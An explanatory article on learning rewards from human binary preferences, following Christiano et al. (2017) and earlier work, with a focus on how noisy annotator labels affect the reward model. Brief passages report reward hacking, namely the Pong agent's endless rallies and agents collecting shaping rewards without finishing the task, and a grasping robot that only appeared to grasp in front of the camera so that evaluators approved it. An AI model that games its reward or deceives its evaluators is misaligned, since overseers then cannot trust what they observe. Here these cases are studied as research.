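# Learning rewards from binary human preferences: the method of Christiano et al. and its treatment of noisy labels

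## Learning a reward from choices between two pieces of behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program by asking people which of two examples of its behaviour is better. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for success. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made it work for Atari games and simulated robots, and companies later applied it to large language models, usually under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat that name as the broader term because it also covers scores, corrections and comments in ordinary language.

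The people who answer the questions, called annotators, sometimes make mistakes. The harm depends on the kind of mistake and on what the learning method assumes about mistakes.

### Agents, policies and rewards

Hopper is a simulated robot with one leg. Many times a second, a program reads the positions and speeds of the robot's joints and sets a torque at each joint. The program is the agent, its readings are observations, and the torques are its actions. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and here it is a neural network. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a number called the reward after every action, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. This total is usually discounted, meaning that later rewards count for less.

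If Hopper's task is to move to the right, the reward can simply be its speed in that direction. A reward for a backflip is harder to write. Anyone watching the robot can tell whether it has done one, but the formula has to work from joint positions and speeds, and weigh height, rotation and landing against each other. Rewarding rotation alone might produce a robot that rolls about on the floor, while rewarding only a finished backflip would give the agent nothing to learn from until it did one by accident. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that agents can then collect these without ever reaching the goal, or leave a game early to avoid losing points.

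The other obvious approach is to show the agent what to do. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward that would explain a demonstration. But people do not have Hopper's body, and they cannot be expected to steer its joints by hand through a backflip. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, even when demonstrations exist, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, the agent has trouble doing better than its demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

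In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) rank what a person can be asked to do, from most to least expertise required: giving a reward for every situation, demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's own attempt, and choosing between two attempts. They also mention medicine, where a designer using numerical rewards has to assign a number to a patient's death. Any such number is fairly arbitrary, and it is hard to find out how it affects the resulting treatment policy except by trial and error.

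### From choices to numbers

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number at every step, and a choice between two clips does not supply one. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second network, the reward model, which assigns a number to each observation and action, and the policy learns from those numbers. Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how the numbers lead to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, but Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s as a way of rating players in a tournament.

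Add up the reward model's numbers over each clip, and write R₁ and R₂ for the two sums. The model then gives the probability that the annotator prefers clip 1 as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

With sums of 3 and 1, the numerator is about 20.1 and the denominator about 22.8, so the probability is about 0.88. Sums of 103 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward, but this does not matter when all the clips have the same length. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same formula to calculate the expected result of a game from the difference between two ratings. A difference of 2 here corresponds to roughly 350 Elo points.

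The sum has no discount, which amounts to assuming that the annotator doesn't care when in the clip something good happens. Christiano and colleagues point this out and say that a discount would have been just as reasonable. Because the rewards are summed, a single comparison can't show which moment led to the preference, but one can work this out from many comparisons of different clips, much as one could estimate the prices of individual groceries from knowing which basket cost more in enough pairs of baskets.

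Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed answers probable. The measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the annotator actually chose. An answer to which the model gave a probability near 1 costs almost nothing. An answer it had all but ruled out costs a great deal:

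| Difference between the sums | Probability of choosing the better clip | Loss if the annotator chose the better clip | Loss if the annotator chose the worse clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.01 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.00 |

Suppose 100 annotators see the same pair and 88 of them choose the first clip. The total loss is then lowest when the first clip's sum is about 2 higher than the second's. If 55 had chosen it, the best difference would be about 0.2. Some disagreement is therefore useful to the method because it gives information about how much better one clip is. A unanimous vote doesn't provide this information, since it only pushes the two sums further apart until something else in the training limits the difference.

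### Three sources of wrong answers

In this research, an answer usually counts as wrong if it conflicts with a true reward that the experimenter knows and the learner does not. Wrong answers arise in at least three ways, and the Bradley-Terry model covers only one of them.

The formula covers only one kind of labelling error, which is hesitation. When two clips are nearly equal in quality, an annotator may choose either. If their rewards differ by 0.2, the formula gives the worse clip about a 45% chance of being chosen, and if they differ by 2, about 12%. Hesitation also depends on the stage of training. Akrour and colleagues describe comparisons as difficult at both the start and the end of a run. At the start, everything the agent shows is equally poor and the annotator has little to go on, while near the end everything is good and the differences are small.

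Annotators also press the wrong key, look away, or mix up left and right, and these slips don't become rarer when one clip is plainly better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a wrong answer at a difference of 10 is about one in 22,000, and no one who labels hundreds of pairs is that reliable. As the last row of the table shows, a slip on such a pair adds as much to the loss as about 14 pairs to which the model assigned even odds, so training strongly pushes the model to shrink a difference that was correct. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that one answer in ten is random.

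Other annotators answer carefully and consistently but by a different standard. In the racing game Enduro, the human annotators tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car, whereas the game gives reward for actually passing one. Some of their answers were therefore wrong by the game's score, but they were good guidance for a beginner, and the agent that learned from them did better than the agent that Christiano and colleagues trained on the score with a comparable algorithm. A consistent misunderstanding of the task would look the same in the data and would do damage. Collecting more answers helps against hesitation and slips, because the correct answers eventually outvote the mistakes, but it also makes the reward model learn a consistent deviation more thoroughly. The learner cannot detect such a deviation from the answers alone. Akrour and colleagues make this point in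 terms of competence and consistency. A program can detect that a user's preferences contradict each other, but not that they fail to serve the user's goal.

### Preference learning before 2017

Kaufmann and colleagues date the field to 2011, when two groups introduced it independently, one including Riad Akrour and the other Weiwei Cheng. The two papers that the 2017 method draws on most appeared in 2012.

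In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli presented an expert with pairs of short runs that began in the same state and asked which run looked more like the behaviour the expert had in mind. Their algorithm kept a probability distribution over possible target policies, rather than learning a reward in the usual sense. It updated this distribution after each answer, assuming that the expert prefers the run closer to what the target policy would have done. The noise in their model is Gaussian, which allows errors on pairs that are hard to tell apart. On clear pairs it allows even fewer errors than the Bradley-Terry model, because the tails of a Gaussian fall off faster.

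The expert in these experiments was a synthetic annotator, a program that knew a good policy and answered with some randomness. The algorithm found the target policy on all four test problems. On the mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, more than 500 random questions were needed to match 50 selected ones. Selection made little difference on two of the other problems. One of the selection rules looked for pairs of policies whose runs differed clearly, partly because experts make mistakes when the runs look alike. The weak point of the experiments is that the annotator's answers came from the same probability model that the learner used to interpret them, so they could not show what happens when people err in some other way. Christiano and colleagues raise this objection and doubt that the method would extend to complex tasks.

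In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had an expert compare whole runs. The agent demonstrates one run at a time, and the expert judges whether it beats the best one so far, which yields one bit of information per run. The algorithm describes each run by the share of time the agent spent in each of a number of typical situations, gives every situation a weight, and looks for weights that agree with the rankings so far. It then picks the next policy to demonstrate by estimating how good the better of the two runs would be once the expert had answered. On the mountain car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the agent sets a drug dose each month for a year, it needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning that had started from an expert demonstration. The expert was again a program, but this one made no mistakes. Akrour and colleagues expected real rankings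 to be noisy, but they assumed that some set of weights would always fit the rankings, because there were so few rankings and so many weights. They left robustness to noise for later work.

The 2017 paper describes the features in this line of work as hand-coded, which is not quite right for *APRIL*, where a clustering algorithm found the typical situations in the agent's own sensor data. The description fits the follow-up work better. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag defined sixteen situations by hand for a small wheeled robot, according to where the lights of a second robot appeared in the camera image.

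That experiment is also one of the few from before 2017 in which people gave the answers. The robot had to drive up to the second robot, and after each attempt one of the researchers touched its front sensors for "better than the best so far" or its back sensors for "worse". All five runs reached the goal within five answers. In one run, the human's third answer mistakenly favoured an attempt that had spent much less time at the goal. The weight on "nothing in sight" then rose above all the others and the policy went wrong, but it recovered after one more answer. Five runs with one mistake are only anecdotal evidence, but they show that a single error can reverse the learned goal when there are so few answers.

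By 2014 the group had an explicit model of error. The user always answers correctly if the true difference between two demonstrations exceeds a threshold δ. Below δ, the chance of a correct answer falls linearly to one half as the difference shrinks to zero, so with δ = 1 a difference of 0.5 gives 75 per cent. Because δ is unknown, the algorithm averages over all values up to a maximum M. The model again covers hesitation between similar demonstrations, but not slips on clearly different ones. It gives zero probability to a wrong answer on a pair that differs by more than M, so if the rule were strictly applied, one such answer would make the algorithm permanently discard the user's true preferences.

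Akrour and colleagues ran simulations in a grid world with 25 squares, varying both the simulated user's real reliability and the reliability that the algorithm assumed. A reliable user made more mistakes when the algorithm assumed the user was unreliable. Under that assumption, the algorithm learns more slowly, so it keeps showing poor demonstrations that are hard to rank, and the user errs on them more often. The error rate therefore depends partly on which pairs the user is shown, and a rate measured in one experiment may not hold in another.

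Christiano and colleagues took their basic loop from Akrour's group and their short clips from Wilson's. Their clips generally start from different states, because they did not assume that an experimenter can reset the world at will. The earlier problems were small, with a few state variables and rewards that were weighted sums of features. Neural networks that learn from screen images need about a hundred times as many answers, by the 2017 paper's estimate, but a clip of a second or two is so quick to judge that the human time grew by less than a factor of ten.

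## The 2017 experiments in Atari games and simulated robots

The policy cannot improve without a reward model, and the reward model needs clips of whatever the policy is currently doing. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained both at once, with three processes running side by side:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator and learns from the reward model's numbers.
2. A selection program cuts pairs of short clips from this behaviour and sends them to an annotator.
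3. A training program fits the reward model to the answers received so far.

The processes run asynchronously, without waiting for one another, because people are too slow for any other arrangement. According to OpenAI's own account of the project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took less than an hour of an annotator's time, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience.

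The reward changes while the policy is learning from it, so behaviour that earned a high reward at one point may earn little after a few dozen new human answers. Christiano et al. therefore chose policy gradient methods, which had already worked with changing rewards elsewhere. For the robots they used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. For Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. They kept the standard settings except for the bonus that TRPO gives the agent for randomness in its actions. They adjusted this bonus because TRPO relies on small steps to keep the agent exploring, which may not be enough when the reward keeps changing.

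### What the annotators saw and what they were told

*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the annotator's screen with a pair of clips from Qbert, a game in which the player changes the colour of blocks by hopping on them. The screen has four buttons under the clips, for "left is better", "right is better", "it's a tie" and "can't tell". The annotator can use the arrow keys instead of the buttons.

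Most of the annotators were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions were to "select the one in which better things happen" and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For Atari, they first had to play the game for five minutes. They were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so a clip was not to be judged better because the agent had more lives left or was on a later level. A clip that began after the agent's death counted as average play, but one that might contain the death itself counted as definitely bad.

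These rules follow from the purpose of the reward model, which is to estimate how good a moment is in itself. The reinforcement learning algorithm then works out which actions lead to good moments later. If annotators favour a clip because it looks likely to lead to points, the agent is rewarded once for reaching that position and again for scoring. One of the conference reviewers of the paper by Christiano and colleagues suspected that people do this anyway, and that it might explain why learned rewards sometimes worked better than the real ones. Instructions can discourage the habit, but researchers can't tell from the data whether an annotator followed them.

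The instructions for the robot tasks ranked the criteria by priority. For Hopper, the annotator first compared how far the robot's centre moved to the right, and used height only if the two clips were roughly tied. This rule is easy to apply, but a reward summed over each clip cannot always reproduce it. Suppose Hopper moves 10, 9 and 8 centimetres in three clips, and is higher in each clip than in the one before. An annotator who treats a difference of one centimetre as a tie will prefer the 9 to the 10 and the 8 to the 9 because of height, but will prefer the 10 to the 8 because it moves two centimetres farther. These preferences form a cycle, so any learned reward will treat at least one of them as an error, even though the annotator followed the instructions exactly.

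Evaluators can also judge only what they can see. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, which aren't visible, so the researchers removed the penalty. The opposite problem came up in a grasping task that OpenAI describes. The robot placed its gripper between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping, and the evaluators approved. Adding thick white lines to the picture solved this particular problem by making depth easier to judge, whereas more answers from the same camera angle would not have solved it.

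The researchers also had to prevent the agent from learning the task without the annotators' answers. They blacked out the score in all seven Atari games, along with the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Several robot tasks normally end the episode when the robot falls over, which already reveals that falling is bad. The researchers replaced this rule with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the annotators' answers.

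### One comparison, from the screen to the policy

Suppose the left clip shows the agent returning the ball in Pong, and the right clip shows it missing. Each clip has 25 steps and lasts 1.7 seconds. The reward model is still poor, and its predicted rewards sum to 0.4 for the left clip and 0.9 for the right. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these sums into a probability of about 0.38 that the annotator will prefer the left clip, but the annotator presses "left".

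The database now stores both clips together with a label μ, which divides a total weight of 1 between them. A choice for the left clip gives μ = (1, 0), a choice for the right clip gives (0, 1), and a tie gives (½, ½). If the annotator presses "can't tell", the program discards the pair. The loss for one stored pair is

$$-\mu(1)\,\ln P(1 \succ 2)\;-\;\mu(2)\,\ln P(2 \succ 1)$$

which in the example comes to about 0.97. The strength with which training pushes the left clip's sum upwards is μ(1) − P(1 ≻ 2), or 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, and it pushes the right clip's sum down equally hard. (The assumption that one answer in ten is random changes these figures slightly.) The push at the network's output is the same for each of the 25 steps, including those in which the ball was nowhere near the paddle, until other comparisons with similar idle moments in losing clips cancel it out.

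If the annotator had pressed "tie", the push would have been 0.5 − 0.38 = 0.12, still in favour of the left clip, and it would have stopped once the sums were equal. A tie therefore gives information about the reward. But two ties on the same pair have the same effect on the loss as one vote for each clip, so training does not distinguish two annotators who agree that the clips are equally good from two who disagree. Discarding "can't tell" answers avoids teaching the model that confusing clips are equal, but the model may then learn little about the situations that people find hardest to judge. The Atari instructions asked contractors to use the "can't tell" button only if they were truly confused.

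The policy has not changed yet. It runs in sixteen copies of the game at once, and at each step the reward model takes the last four frames and outputs a reward. After every five steps, A2C compares the rewards with its earlier predictions and adjusts the action probabilities. If the reward model now gives more reward to frames in which the paddle meets the ball, moves that bring the paddle to the ball become more likely. The annotator's answer therefore affects the policy only through frames that the network treats as similar to those the annotator saw, but it can do so many thousands of times.

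### Fitting a reward model to a few hundred answers

A neural network can easily memorise 700 answers without learning anything that applies to new clips. To guard against this, Christiano's group trained three reward models, called predictors, each on its own sample of the database. Each sample was as large as the database but drawn with replacement, so some answers appeared several times and others not at all. They also held out 1/e of the data, about 37%, as a validation set for each predictor. A sample drawn with replacement in this way misses the same share of the database on average.

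The program regularises the network with a penalty on large weights, which it adjusts so that the loss on the validation set stays between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training set. A higher ratio means that the network is memorising the training answers, so the program strengthens the penalty. This should also limit the damage from isolated wrong answers, since a network can usually fit these only by memorising them. In some tasks the researchers added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

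The policy's reward is the average of the three predictors' outputs, each normalised to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Without this step, a predictor with larger outputs would dominate the average. Normalising fixes the arbitrary zero point and preserves the relative sizes of the rewards, but it discards their overall scale, which reflects how decisive the annotators were.

The three predictors also help to choose the questions. The program takes about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs from the agent's latest behaviour and uses each predictor to estimate the probability that one clip will be preferred to the other. It then shows the annotator the pairs on which the predictions vary most, which are not necessarily those whose outcome is most uncertain. A pair with predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 is selected, while a pair with three predictions of 0.5 has little chance of selection,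 although the average is the same. In principle this should spare people some of the near-ties on which they hesitate. Christiano's group call the method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be.

The first batch of questions shows an untrained policy moving at random. In Atari, the reward model trains on the answers to this batch for 200 passes before the policy starts learning, because otherwise the policy might permanently learn bad behavior from an untrained reward model. After the first batch, the rate of questions falls steadily, reaching half its starting value after 2 million steps for the robots and 5 million for Atari. The Atari reward model trains only on the latest 3,000 answers, so by the end of a run with 5,500, the first 2,500 are no longer used, including any mistakes in them.

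| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 1.7 seconds (25 steps) |
| Comparisons from an untrained policy | 25% | 500 |
| Reward model | two layers of 64 units | four convolutional layers, then a layer of 64 units |
| Policy training | TRPO | A2C |
| Runs with synthetic labels | 5 per setting | 3 per setting |
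| Runs with human labels | 1 | 1 |

Annotators took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer a question, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, labelling cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing about $25. They saw little point in reducing the number of questions much further, because computing already cost nearly as much as labelling.

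Accounts differ on how much of the agent's behaviour people saw. The paper gives less than 1%, while the abstract that Christiano and colleagues supplied for the proceedings gives about 0.1%, as do Leike and colleagues. For Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips make 275,000 steps out of a run of 50 million, or about 0.55%, so "less than 1%" is the safer figure.

### Robots: 700 comparisons

Agents learned each robot task in three ways. One agent learned from 700 human answers, others from 350, 700 or 1,400 answers by a synthetic annotator, and a third group from the true reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. The synthetic annotator always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so its labels contained no errors. The performance gap between agents trained on human labels and those trained on synthetic labels therefore roughly measures the effect of human imperfection on performance.

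With 700 error-free synthetic labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although their progress was less stable. Depending on the task, 700 human labels were about as useful as 350 to 700 synthetic ones.

The exact ratios are only a rough guide, because reinforcement learning gives different results from one run to the next and each human result is a single run compared with an average of five. On Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers gave the answers because time was short, so these results are weak evidence of how well contractors would do. On Hopper, progress was irregular because a contractor departed from the labelling schedule. The answers were badly timed rather than wrong, but both problems can have a similar effect on the final score.

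Ant, a four-legged robot, did significantly better with human labels than with synthetic ones. The researchers told annotators to judge first whether the robot was upright and only then its speed. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. The result is good evidence that a different standard can be better for training than the true reward. It is weaker evidence that human judgement itself helped, because the researchers set the standard, and a program with the same order of priorities might have done as well.

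The strangest result was that agents trained with 1,400 labels from the synthetic annotator did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The annotator had no information beyond that reward and reported only which of two clips had more of it. Christiano's group suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, and so gave the agent useful feedback sooner. In the conference version, they added that small changes in the scale of the rewards, or the bonus for random actions, might be responsible. A reviewer found the first explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. Another reviewer thought that people judge future prospects, which might explain the results with human labels but not this one, because the synthetic annotator only added up the rewards within each clip. None of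 the experiments distinguishes between the remaining explanations.

### Atari: 5,500 comparisons

The Atari games were harder, and results varied widely between games even with synthetic labels. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning or come close. On Seaquest and Qbert, the agents got near that level but took longer. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved substantially but never reached it. Their score on Breakout was 20, or 50 with enough labels. Wrong answers cannot explain these shortfalls, because the synthetic annotator makes no mistakes. Possible causes include the limits of the reward model and the agent's failure to find good behaviour.

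On most games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40% fewer. The latter comparison is between two learning curves, one of them from a single run, and doesn't show that 40% of the human labels were wasted, let alone wrong.

Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap. The contractors may have made mistakes, or different contractors working on the same run may have applied different standards. They also worked at uneven rates, which can concentrate their labels in a narrow part of the game. Labels given in a burst mostly cover what the policy was doing at the time, so the reward model gets none for the policy's next behavior. The experiment does not show how much each factor contributed, so it gives no estimate of how often the contractors were wrong.

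Qbert is the clearest failure. With human labels, the agent never learned to beat the first level, while synthetic labels eventually brought its performance close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano's group think that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and hard to judge. If so, clips of under two seconds showed the annotators too little for them to give useful answers, and playing the game for five minutes beforehand did not make up for it. Leike and colleagues say that the system "failed to work at all" in both Qbert and Breakout, which is hard to reconcile with the progress that Christiano's group report for Breakout with synthetic labels.

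In Enduro, the agent trained on human preferences beat its counterpart trained on the game's score. Random steering rarely leads to overtaking, so an agent that gets points only for passing cars learns little at first. The same problem affected the agent trained with the synthetic annotator, which judged clips by the same score. The human-trained agent did about as well as DQN, another standard algorithm that learns from the score, so its advantage depended partly on the algorithm it was compared with.

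### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The tasks so far all had a true reward, which the researchers needed to measure success. They also used the same settings to teach Hopper to do backflips, a task with no such reward, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. OpenAI reports that its researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Their formula starts with the speed of backward rotation and increases it according to the robot's height, with two smaller terms for joint effort and backward movement. It worked, but the flip looked much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

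Two further behaviours took similar effort. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. An agent in Enduro learned from about 1,300 to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, but changes in the background disrupted its behaviour. Enduro's scenery changes with the weather and time of day, and a reward model that works from the screen can predict a different reward when the scenery changes, even if the agent is driving equally well.

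These results are demonstrations, because without a true reward there is no score to report, only videos. The researchers also gave all the answers themselves, knowing both what they wanted and how the algorithm would use their answers. Their labels are therefore the cleanest human labels in the project, and the 900 comparisons used for a backflip don't show how many a contractor would need.

### Removing parts of the method

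Christiano's group removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered. They also tried replacing the comparisons with scores. They used synthetic labels, with 700 per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game, and averaged the results over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the Atari games. Because these labels contained no mistakes, the experiments show only what each part contributes with a perfect annotator. Regularisation and averaging over several predictors might well help more when some of the answers are wrong, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

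In Pong, collecting all the labels at the start of training sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, so it repeated the same sequence of shots in endless rallies. An agent that has just started training mostly misses the ball, so the early clips give the reward model many chances to learn that missing is bad and few to learn that scoring is good. Once the policy has improved, it reaches situations that no one has labelled, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Leike and colleagues explain that it can then overestimate the reward, and the agent learns to seek out those situations. This is known as reward hacking, and it can happen even when every label is correct. If labels arrived throughout training, an annotator would soon see the rallies and mark them down. When Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended the method in *Reward learning from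 human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, they found lasting reward hacking only with reward models that no longer received new labels.

Continuing to collect comparisons during training keeps the agent on course, but it does not guarantee a correct reward model. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by using frozen reward models to train new agents from scratch. On Half-Cheetah, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. When the original agent trained for 8 million steps in total, most of the labelled clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million the clips varied much more in quality. McKinney's group suspect that the reward model from the longer run was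 trained on too few examples of bad running to guide an untrained agent. The 2017 scores measure only agents trained alongside their reward models, so they show that the method trains good policies, but not that it recovers the true reward.

Choosing pairs of clips at random sometimes worked better than choosing those the predictors disagreed about most, although selecting by disagreement was meant to save human effort. This may be because the three networks disagree most about unusual clips, so the annotator spends time on rare situations and gives less feedback on common ones. Ibarz and colleagues also found that selecting by disagreement brought no gain and slowed their updates, so they went back to random pairs.

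The test with a single predictor had to use random questions, because one predictor has no others to disagree with. The appropriate comparison is therefore with the random-question variant, not the full method. Christiano et al. report learning curves for the single-predictor variant and for the one without the weight penalty, but do not discuss either in the text. Work by McKinney et al. suggests that learning curves may not show the benefit of using several predictors. They used a small world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agent did almost equally well whether the reward came from one network or from the average of five. New agents trained on the average all did at least as well as the original, but many trained on a single network did much worse, because it gave high rewards by accident in the outer room, which the original agent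 had rarely visited. Averaging reduces such errors because five networks seldom make the same one.

### How long a clip should be

In the last variant, the annotator compared single frames instead of clips. The researchers ran it only on the robots, because the Atari reward model needs several frames in a row. Performance differed greatly between frames and clips, and they estimate that matching the clip results with single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons.

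Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. An answer about a 25-step clip gives some information about every step, and a longer clip is more likely to contain an event that matters. But the answer is still a choice between two options, and it is not 25 times as informative as one about single frames, particularly because neighbouring frames look much the same. Longer clips also make it less clear which moment decided the choice. If labels were priced by the frame, single frames would be the better option.

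The expense comes from the annotator's time. People needed a while just to understand what they were looking at in very short clips. According to the conference version by Christiano and colleagues, early experiments showed that cutting clips to less than one or two seconds hardly saved any time per answer. Above that length, the time rose roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers therefore aimed for the shortest clip in this proportional range, which took the annotator little more time than an even shorter one.

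The best clip length also depends on the game. In Atari, longer clips were often easier to judge because they gave more context. A still image of Pong, for example, does not show which way the ball is moving. Qbert's clips had the same 25 steps as those of the other games, so its annotators may have needed longer ones, but the researchers did not report testing this.

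## Asking for a choice instead of a score

Christiano and colleagues could have asked annotators to score each clip, say from 0 to 100, and trained the reward model to predict the scores. They used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, especially on the robot tasks and on new behaviours such as the backflip. They report this from experience and give no figures. They did test whether comparisons or scores make the better training target, but a program supplied both without error, so the test can't show how consistent people are.

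### Why scores drift

Suppose an annotator scores clips of Hopper out of 100. Early in training the robot mostly falls over, and a clip with one decent hop might get 70. An hour later the robot is running, and the annotator has only 30 points left for everything better than that hop. A second annotator who joins now may give the same hop 10. The reward model then receives contradictory scores even though the two annotators agree about what is good.

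*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) describes this as a general weakness of rating. Even after careful training, people use the scale differently, and the same person may use it differently on another day. The paper's example is LIVE, a popular collection of image-quality ratings. Its creators collected them in seven sessions, each limited to one type of distortion, and then needed eight further experiments to align the seven scales.

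Comparisons need no such alignment, because the annotator judges the two clips against each other. But two annotators who weigh height and speed differently will disagree whether they give scores or comparisons.

### Errors and times in seven crowd experiments

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the difference on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They ran seven experiments, each with 100 workers who earned 20 cents apiece. Workers were randomly assigned either to enter a number for every item or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the higher number. To make the two formats comparable, the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. A tie counted as half an error.

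| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring, after conversion | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between US cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Frequencies of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
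| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Search results and taglines have no correct answer, so for these two tasks the figures give the share of answers on which workers disagreed.

People made fewer errors comparing than scoring in every task. This is surprising because a list of scores already implies an answer for every pair. If people compared two items by scoring each in their heads and checking which score was higher, comparisons derived from their scores would be just as accurate as direct ones. (Information theory has a general result to this effect, the data-processing inequality, by which processing data cannot add information to it.) Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare in this way. In the city task, workers who estimated distances ordered them little better than chance, while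 those who only picked the longer distance were right 83% of the time.

The advantage varies a lot between tasks, however. For taglines it is two percentage points, which could be chance with about 50 workers per format. On spelling, workers' accuracy was close to chance in both formats. Judging which robot moved farther is probably more like judging circles than proofreading, but none of these workers judged an agent's behaviour.

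Workers finished a whole task in 27% to 73% less time when they compared items in pairs than when they scored them, but they probably gave fewer answers. If each item appeared in only one pair, they gave half as many, and a single comparison was faster than a single score in only four of the seven tasks.

In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, Checco and Demartini (2016) had 600 crowd workers judge ten paintings with one to five stars, with any positive whole number, and by choosing between the paintings in all 45 possible pairs. Each worker then saw the three rankings without being told which was which. The ranking from pairs was the favourite of 243 workers, compared with 107 for stars and 98 for free numbers. But it used 45 answers instead of 10, and ten paintings cannot all get different star ratings, so some of its lead may come from extra data and finer resolution. The 45 choices also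 took the most time in total. Free numbers took the longest per question, and workers complained that they had to keep all their earlier numbers in mind.

### When comparisons give the better estimate

A comparison can be more reliable than a score and still be less useful, because it contains less. Shah and colleagues analyse this trade-off with a simple model. Every item has a true quality. A score is that quality plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison depends on the difference between two qualities plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ_o, and names whichever item comes out ahead. The researchers then ask how small an average squared error the best possible estimation method can guarantee, given *n* answers spread evenly over *d* items or over all their pairs. For scores it is

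$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

and for comparisons it lies somewhere between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Here κ is the probability of a right answer multiplied by the probability of a wrong one, for the most unequal pair that the model allows. It reaches its maximum of ¼ when right and wrong answers are equally likely even for that pair.

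All three expressions contain *d*/*n*, so the number of items and the number of answers cancel when one format is set against the other. Once there are enough answers for the theorem to apply, collecting more does not change which format is better. That depends only on the noise, and comparisons are better if theirs is "low enough". The theorem leaves this threshold very vague. With κ = ¼ in the formulas, comparisons are certain to be better only if scores are about nine times as noisy, and scores are certain to be better only if they have less than a seventieth of the noise of comparisons. Most real tasks presumably fall in between. Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few answers of each kind on items whose true values are known, to measure the noise.

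They also estimated the true values in three of their tasks from the answers of five workers at a time, repeating this 100 times with different workers. For city distances, comparisons halved the squared error, from 0.33 to 0.17. Comparisons did slightly better for piano notes (0.44 against 0.51), and scores did very slightly better for spelling (0.350 against 0.358), where both formats were about equally noisy. Only the difference for city distances is large compared with the variation between repetitions. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks. The way the researchers measured error favoured comparisons, because they first stretched every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, which supplied the overall scale that comparisons cannot determine.

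### Exact scores as a training target

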